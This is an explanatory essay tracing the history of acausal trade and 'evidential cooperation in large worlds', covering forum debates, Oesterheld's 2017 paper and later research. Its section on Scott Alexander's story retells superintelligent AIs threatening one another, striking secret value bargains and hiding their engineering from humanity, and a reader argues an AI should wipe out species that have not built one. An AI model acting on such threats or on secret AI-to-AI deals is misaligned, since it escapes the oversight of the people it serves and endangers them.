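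Another commenter, Lumifer, objected that "counterfactual" means made up, and that you can't trade with a figment of your own imagination. If the other branches of quantum mechanics exist, he argued, the people in them aren't counterfactual. Other readers compared the idea to saying of a friend, "they would have done the same for me". Lumifer replied that this describes a real friend and an act of altruism. One reader explained that the friend who returns the favour is imaginary when you help, but the better you know your friend, the more likely the real one would help you later. Lumifer called this a convoluted way to describe helping a member of your own group.

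Cotton-Barratt replied that in one version the partners aren't in your mind at all, and that in the other you act as though you were trading with an imaginary partner because this is a manageable way to trade with real people who do the same. This answers the charge of incoherence but partly concedes Lumifer's point about the name, because the trade is always with somebody real. Between friends, who will see each other again, gratitude and reputation explain the behaviour without any trade across worlds. The theory adds most where those explanations don't apply, as with a stranger you will never meet again, but your confidence in a partner is also lowest there.

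A later commenter, kokotajlod, asked how such an agreement could be enforced. Two AIs might simulate each other and check that each has altered itself to keep the agreement, but he didn't think humans could do this. He also thought that trading with real people in another universe was just ordinary acausal trade, and asked for a fuller explanation of the other motive. Nobody answered him in the thread. A human can at best guess that people who think about reversed positions tend to act on the thought, and the reliability of that guess depends on the evidence that they do.

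### Alexander's story

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a short story about these ideas around 2012, before Bostrom's and Cotton-Barratt's proposals. The website he wrote it for later went down, and he republished the story in March 2017 as Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017).

The story opens more than two billion years ago, when a newly built AI called 9-tsiak wakes up in the middle of a galaxy. It calculates that it is almost certainly not the oldest superintelligence in the universe, and that an older one will be strong enough to destroy it. It simulates the oldest AI it can imagine, "Older Brother", and tries to negotiate its surrender. Older Brother answers that it had the same fears when it woke up, because the oldest AI cannot know that it is the oldest.

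He describes two star systems a thousand light years apart, each of which may have built a superintelligence that the other can't yet see. Each AI thinks it has an even chance of being the weaker one and losing everything. They can agree that whichever turns out stronger will protect the other's values, perhaps through a "values handshake", in which both adopt an average of their goals. 9-tsiak accepts the deal.

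Older Brother then asks 9-tsiak to spare the species that will one day build him, in case he doesn't exist yet. 9-tsiak objects that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". Older Brother replies that if he does exist, he will destroy any AI that hasn't committed to sparing his makers in the case where he doesn't. 9-tsiak gives in and promises to leave every such planet untouched and to hide its engineering. In the final scene, set in 2114, a man asks the sixty-year-old AI that rules Earth why humanity never saw any aliens, and the AI says that it was responsible.

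Unlike agents in separate universes, the two AIs expect to meet, so either can check on the other and carry out a threat. Older Brother also backs his demand on behalf of his makers with a threat, so an agent that refused all acausal blackmail, as Yudkowsky had recommended, might have to refuse the demand.

One reader of the 2017 version, Loquat, thought the demand failed for a simpler reason. An AI that is considering it already exists, and nothing it does can undo its creation. Loquat concluded that the AI should make peace with any AIs it meets and wipe out species that haven't built one yet. Another reader, who had defended the demand, noticed the similarity to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where you can already see the money. Someone who would take only one box, as Drescher recommends, will think the AI should spare those species anyway, and someone who would take both will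 agree with Loquat.

Whether existing AIs would accept the bargain depends on what they want. A reader called aphyer pointed out that a paperclip maximizer that values every paperclip equally would rather have a 50.001% chance of a universe full of paperclips than be certain of half a universe. If it valued paperclips in proportion to the square root of their number, it would take the certain half unless its chance of winning everything was above about 71%. The usual kind of paperclip maximizer, which values every paperclip equally, would accept an equal split only if it expected to be the weaker side or if a war would destroy part of what they were fighting over.

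## What the 2017 paper on multiverse-wide cooperation took from the earlier discussions

Bostrom suggested in 2014 that other civilizations might be more likely to share influence if we decided to share ours, but he did not develop the idea. Oesterheld did so over more than a hundred pages in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). He combined Hofstadter's superrationality with the large universe that cosmologists describe, and called the result *multiverse-wide superrationality* (MSR). He argued that people who care about what happens in distant places should promote the values of similar reasoners there, because this makes those reasoners more likely to do the same for them.

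Oesterheld uses "multiverse" to mean any reality with many agents who can't interact with each other, including a single infinite space. Because these agents exist, his argument doesn't need Nesov's claim that you can trade with a world that never came about.

### Twenty players and a donation

Oesterheld starts with a simplified version of Hofstadter's experiment. Twenty people receive the same letter and answer C or D without consulting each other. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, and answering D gives the player who chose it $5. Each player cares only about her own bank balance, and the letter says that they all think alike about strange problems like this.

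| | All nineteen others answer C | All nineteen others answer D |
|---|---|---|
| **You answer C** | $38 | $0 |
| **You answer D** | $43 | $5 |

You get $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. But each player gets only $5 if everyone defects, compared with $38 if everyone cooperates. If your cooperating raises each other player's probability of cooperating by *d*, you gain 19 × $2 × *d* on average. This is more than the $5 you give up if *d* is above 5/38, or about 13%. With a thousand other players, *d* would only need to exceed 0.25%. Weaker resemblances are therefore enough in larger groups where each player can benefit all the others, which is a large part of why he turns to the multiverse.

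His second example has two agents with different values. You care only about reducing suffering, and your world has very little of it left. You can reduce it further, which is worth 1 to you and to everyone who shares your goal. Or you can create a happy society that makes art and does science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about those things. In another world, someone cares mainly about art and interesting things. Her world is already full of them, but it also has wars, lonely people, blood sports and suffering wild animals. She could relieve much of that suffering and lose very little.

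If you and the other agent each work only for your own values, you each add 1 to your own side. If you each work for the other's values, you each receive 100. Suppose your choice to help raises by *d* the probability that the other agent helps. You give up 1 and gain 100*d* on average, so helping is worthwhile when *d* is above 1%. The payoffs have the same structure as those of Nesov's agents A and B on either side of the fork, with 100 in place of 3.

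### What he took from Drescher, Almond and Bostrom

Oesterheld says he thought of the idea after a conversation with Lukas Gloor about decision theory and the multiverse. He then discussed it at length with Gloor, Carl Shulman and Brian Tomasik before writing the paper. An appendix lists the earlier related work he knew of. He had found only side remarks and particular applications, and no substantive discussion of cooperation across the multiverse based on similar reasoning.

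Oesterheld credits Drescher with the most extensive analysis of superrationality he knew of, and says it strongly influenced the paper's chapter on the subject. He also notes that Drescher defends Everett's many-worlds interpretation in the same book without connecting it to superrationality, a connection the 2017 paper makes.

The 2017 paper takes from Drescher the point that the person you help need not be the person who helps you. It illustrates this with a long list of participants who don't know their places on it. Each can give the next person $5 or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person before her, so ordinary reciprocity can't get started, even if the game is repeated. But if the players think alike, a player who gives the $5 can expect that the person before her has done so too, which leaves her with $5 instead of $2.

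The arrangement fails if the players know their places and base their choices on them. The first player has nobody before her, so she keeps her $2. The second knows this and expects nothing, so he keeps his, and every later player does the same. Oesterheld thinks they can avoid this by choosing as they would have before learning their places, as Dai's updateless theory recommends. He applies the same reasoning to a powerful civilization that discovers a primitive one and considers seizing its resources. If civilizations reason alike, the powerful civilization's decision is evidence about how stronger civilizations will treat it.

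Almond contributed the slogan "lack of knowledge is power", which Oesterheld refines to "lack of knowledge is evidential power". The less you know about what the others will do, the more evidence your own choice gives you about it. In Oesterheld's example, you are about to post your answer, C (cooperate), when the postal worker reads it and tells you that, according to his nearly perfect predictions, eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Cooperating now gets you $2 and defecting $7. Your choice is no longer evidence about the others, because you have better evidence. If the postal worker tells everyone such things, everyone defects and ends up worse off than if no one had been told. We will probably never receive such news about people in distant galaxies.

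The appendix lists Almond's proposals about simulated civilizations as applications of the idea, and quotes Bostrom's remark about sharing influence. It also mentions Bostrom's suggestion that we might mix other values into an AI's goals for a similar reason. Neither Almond nor Bostrom had worked out a general rule for how much weight to give the values of strangers.

### Away from Earth

Drescher thought the argument gives people reasons to treat their neighbours well, but Oesterheld thinks it seldom matters between people on Earth, where we have other evidence about what people will do and comparatively few agents resemble us. We also meet repeatedly, so ordinary rewards and punishments already support a great deal of cooperation.

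He also denies that superrationality derives "ought" from "is". He imagines an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic because her neighbours punish anyone who doesn't. She has found an unexpected way to serve her old goals, but nobody would call this a new foundation for morality. Similarly, someone who serves other people's values to get more of what she wants has not come to care about those people. This agrees with Yudkowsky's complaint that Drescher was trying to get too much "ought" out of decision theory.

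His own argument therefore applies only to people who already care about distant places, not to someone who cares only about her own life or her own planet. It also can't help beings whose values we can't affect. He invents an alien species, the Namuhs, who reason about such problems better than we do but care only about Namuhs, and who couldn't exist under our laws of physics. We can't benefit them, so their skill at decision theory makes no difference to what we should do.

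### Reasoning alike instead of modelling each other

Fox and his co-authors had described traders who predict each other, and Barasz and colleagues had worked out how two programs can do this if each has the other's code. Oesterheld regards superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents' similarity links their choices. Neither agent has to simulate the other, which avoids an endless regress of predictions.

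This also changes who can take part. Most earlier writers had discussed acausal trade between superintelligent AIs, since people can't model an alien mind in any detail. But a person can judge that others who have thought about the same problem in a similar way will probably reach the same answer. Oesterheld therefore recommends his argument to people now. Cotton-Barratt had also wanted a version that people could use, but his relied on imagining two people swapping places, which is difficult when the other party is an unknown being in another galaxy.

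The objection that we don't know what distant strangers want had already come up in the 2012 discussion on LessWrong. Oesterheld reports that many people also raised it with him in private. He answers that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth hold many different values, and we have no good reason to think that ours prevail elsewhere. He suggests starting from what humans value and asking which of those values biological and cultural evolution would tend to produce on other planets.

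One of Oesterheld's examples is a set of studies by Paul Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine society in 2050 if, for instance, it had legalized marijuana or dealt with climate change. People supported a policy mainly when they expected it to make future people more caring and moral, and expectations about wealth, technology and crime mattered less. If distant strangers feel the same way about us, they would want us to become kinder as well as richer. Oesterheld treats the finding as an illustration, because the participants may have valued kindness as a means to happiness and were not thinking about aliens.

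Much of the practical advice in "Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making" favours actions that many value systems would welcome, which avoids the problem of not knowing exactly what others want. The paper suggests that people give up small gains for their own values when these would cause large losses for others, and that they help opposing groups on Earth to cooperate. It also argues that it is especially important for future superintelligent AIs to reason correctly about decision theory, because they would be better than we are at finding out what others want and could stop spending resources on cooperation if they discovered that nobody else was there.

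### Weak links and large numbers

The most doubtful step is extending the argument from players who are nearly copies of each other to strangers who merely think somewhat alike. Oesterheld argues that a large number of agents makes up for weak correlations between their decisions and ours. Suppose that 99.99% of agents make decisions unrelated to ours. If the remaining agents number a billion, and our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators.

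He distinguishes this from arguments that rely on a tiny chance of an enormous reward. If a box holds a million balls, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains some blue balls. The comparison works only if the chances are independent. A doubt about whether your choice is evidence of anybody else's applies to all billion agents at once, so it doesn't average out. He acknowledges that someone who rejects the underlying assumptions won't be persuaded.

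Large numbers of agents also help only if each act of cooperation benefits many of them. In a calculation of his own, *n* agents choose alike, and each can either gain *b* for itself or give *B* to each of *k* others picked at random. If all of them give, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of being among any one giver's beneficiaries, so it receives *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *B* = *kB* on average, regardless of *n*. If your giving raises the chance of the others' giving by only 1%, you should expect about 0.01*kB* in return for giving up *b*.

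The numbers do matter if agents care about results everywhere, because one person's work for a value then benefits everyone who shares it. In the example of the suffering reducers and the art lovers, suppose that your choice is linked to those of a billion agents, half on each side. If your helping means that 1% more of each half help the other side, then 5 million suffering reducers each give up 1 unit and 5 million art lovers each contribute 100. The suffering reducers, your side, lose 5 million units and gain 500 million, and the one unit you give up yourself is negligible. If the link is a thousand times weaker, the gain is still a hundred times the loss.

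But this assumes that your choice is as much evidence about the art lovers as about people who share your values. If it is evidence that 1% more of your own side will help but only 0.005% more of the other side, your side loses 5 million and gains 2.5 million, and you should go on reducing suffering. The argument can still work when the evidence is very weak, as long as it is not much weaker for people who want different things.

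Oesterheld considers the possibility that we have such links only with near-copies, who would share our values anyway. He replies that people can use the same decision theory to pursue almost any goals. Twenty sadists playing the donation game for hours of torture instead of money would have the same reason to cooperate as anyone else. Yudkowsky and Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter, yet have very different values. These examples show that people with different goals can reason alike about cooperation, but not how much weaker the links become as the goals diverge, which Oesterheld has not measured.

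He also asks whether some agents might do the opposite of what we do, so that our cooperating would make them defect. He expects few of them, because there is little reason for evolution to produce minds that reason as we do and then reverse the answer. Also, the members of a large group can all act alike, but they can't all do the opposite of one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same.

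Evidence about actual people is mixed. In experiments that followed work by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in 1992, people played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When told that the other player had defected, 97% defected, compared with 84% when told that the other player had cooperated and only 63% when told nothing. A causal reasoner should defect in all three cases. Someone who takes her own choice as evidence about the other player's has a reason to cooperate only when she doesn't know what he did, so the results fit that kind of reasoning.

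The usual explanation is that people were confused, and Oesterheld leans towards thinking that people have no strong intuitions of this sort in everyday life. He concludes that people who take the argument seriously have only weak links with the average person, so the group that matters is the people and other beings who have thought about such problems. That group was tiny on Earth in 2017, and he admits that its members' values may simply reflect who happened to come across the idea.

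The size of the universe raises another difficulty. His calculations use finite numbers, but the simplest reason to believe in so many distant agents is that space is infinite. If there are already infinitely many cooperators, adding ten million doesn't obviously increase the total. He expects a solution to preserve most conclusions of the finite case, but he doesn't have one.

### One sum of values, and Dai's compromise

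Oesterheld concludes that all the cooperators should maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's values. Suppose you and a partner can each produce either 10 units of value for yourself or 15 for the other. If you both count your own values double, you each compare 20 with 15 and keep your 10. If you both count the two sides equally, you each give and receive 15. Any bias towards your own values makes you miss some gains like these, and your partners are likely to have the same bias.

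He justifies using a sum by citing a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If the compromise ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever everybody likes it at least as much, it must be a weighted sum of the individual values. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. He rejects the obvious method of scaling everyone's values from 0 to 1 and adding them up, because a millionaire who cooperated with a beggar on those terms would spend half her fortune on his wishes and get little back. He prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain from joining, perhaps adjusted for the resources each brings, and he leaves the exact formula open.

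He also gives a case in which no weights work well. Three players own cakes and can send each other pieces:

| | Likes | Owns | Value of what they own | Owns after one possible exchange | Value after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | Vanilla twice as much as strawberry | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 5 |
| **Player 2** | Strawberry four times as much as vanilla | 3 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry | 4 |
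| **Player 3** | Both equally | 1 strawberry | 1 | 2 vanilla | 2 |

Everyone gains from this exchange. But a player who maximizes a weighted sum sends all the strawberry cake to whoever has the highest weighted value for it, and does the same with the vanilla. Two flavours can go to at most two people, so somebody gets nothing. The only way to avoid this is to choose weights that make two players exactly tie, and then the sum doesn't determine how to divide the cake between them.

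Dai had reached a similar compromise in 2009, when he inferred from Nesov's claim about possible worlds that all sufficiently reflective agents would end up with the same preferences. His compromise covered agents in every possible world, as long as they could identify each other, while Oesterheld's covers agents who exist, reason as we do and care about what happens in distant places. Dai's agents keep to the compromise because they can predict one another, whereas Oesterheld's do so because breaking it would be evidence that the others have broken it too.

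Nesov and Oesterheld also treat power differently. Nesov wanted to weight agents by their control over the world, which for agents who never came to exist meant roughly their probability. Oesterheld asks what each agent gains by joining, and power matters because an agent who contributes more will expect more. Both approaches put the poor in a weak position, as Oesterheld recognizes when he compares his sum with a utilitarianism that counts everyone's wishes equally.

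Like Dai, Oesterheld describes his cooperators as switching to a new utility function. But his view is closer to Nesov's, because they adopt the new function only to serve their original one. An agent who learned that it was alone would have no reason to keep serving the others.

Although he includes only agents who exist, something like Nesov's counterfactual trade appears in his discussion of when to fix the weights. Two players learn that tomorrow each will get a button that sends 1 unit of cake to themselves and another that sends 1.2 units to the other player. The cake will be either all strawberry or all vanilla. Player 1 values a unit of strawberry at 2 and a unit of vanilla at 1, and player 2 the reverse. If the flavours are equally likely, their best plan today is to agree to send all the cake to whoever prefers the flavour. That player then receives 2.2 units worth 4.4, so the plan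 is worth 2.2 to each on average, compared with 1.5 if each keeps their own cake.

If the machine turns out to make vanilla, player 1 gets nothing under this plan, whereas he would have had 1 by keeping his cake. Oesterheld thinks player 1 should still follow the plan. He would then be giving up 1 for the sake of what he would have received if the machine had made strawberry, just as you do when you pay Omega after the coin lands tails. Someone who refuses to pay Omega can accept most of the 2017 argument, but not this part.

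### Influence or rediscovery

Oesterheld's reference list omits the June 2009 thread and mentions Dai only in the title of McAllister's paper on updateless decision theory. The appendix on related work names neither Dai nor Nesov. It says acausal trade has been "mostly informally discussed" and cites Bostrom as well as Barasz and colleagues. Oesterheld explains the Counterfactual Mugging, which Nesov devised, but cites a 2014 thesis by Daniel Hintze for it.

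In his 2017 paper, Caspar Oesterheld took a good deal from the forums. He relies on updateless reasoning, and says that it and timeless decision theory arose from discussions on LessWrong. For discussions and comments, he thanks Joshua Fox, who co-wrote the wiki's account of acausal trade, and Cotton-Barratt, who in 2015 had described many traders converging on an average of everyone's interests. Either could have given him the idea of a common compromise, but he doesn't say when those exchanges took place.

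The way Oesterheld derives his sum suggests that he reached it separately. Dai and Nesov had used the core, while he uses Harsanyi's theorem and methods for comparing values that he found in writing on moral uncertainty, the question of how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. Others have also reached this conclusion, including a participant in the 2012 discussion. If you accept that agents can cooperate without contact, and you want them to capture all the available gains, you need little further argument to arrive at a shared sum of values.

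Oesterheld therefore more likely rediscovered the sum independently, though the earlier discussions more likely influenced the decision theory behind it. A missing citation is weak evidence that someone hasn't read a source, particularly a comment thread. But if Oesterheld didn't know the thread, his agreement with it is slightly stronger evidence for their shared conclusion, since two people using different tools reached nearly the same result. Both assumed that correlated choices give reasons to act, so their agreement can't support that assumption.

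### How the claims have fared

The idea is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL). The new name suggests a closer tie to evidential decision theory than the 2017 paper had, since Oesterheld meant his argument to work under most non-causal decision theories. The EA Forum's *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* explains that by doing things that are good for similar agents, "we learn that they take actions that are good for us". That is too strong for most of these agents, because their links to us are weak and we learn only that they are slightly more likely to act in ways that are good for us.

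The claim about a single sum has gained the most support. Oesterheld was "moderately confident" that any compromise biased towards one's own values leaves gains unclaimed, but he had no proof. Treutlein's 2023 formal model, which also requires a shared weighted sum, provides much of one. Treutlein prefers to set the weights with the Nash bargaining solution, while Oesterheld thought the most promising method was to equalize how widely each agent's values vary across outcomes. This disagreement matters in practice because people who can't confer would have to settle on the same method.

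The claim about correlation has had less success. The argument requires that our choices not be linked too much more weakly to those of distant people with other values than to those of distant people who share ours, though neither link has to be close. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this work lists two pieces from 2023, "Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?" and "When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?", where EDT is evidential decision theory. The first bears on whether superintelligent AIs are among the agents whose choices are linked to ours. If they hold most of the resources in the universe and don't reason as we do, our decisions are evidence only about the smaller share that beings like us control.

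Some of the research took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk and its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute. The center now says that ECL "is not currently one of our research priorities", without giving a reason.
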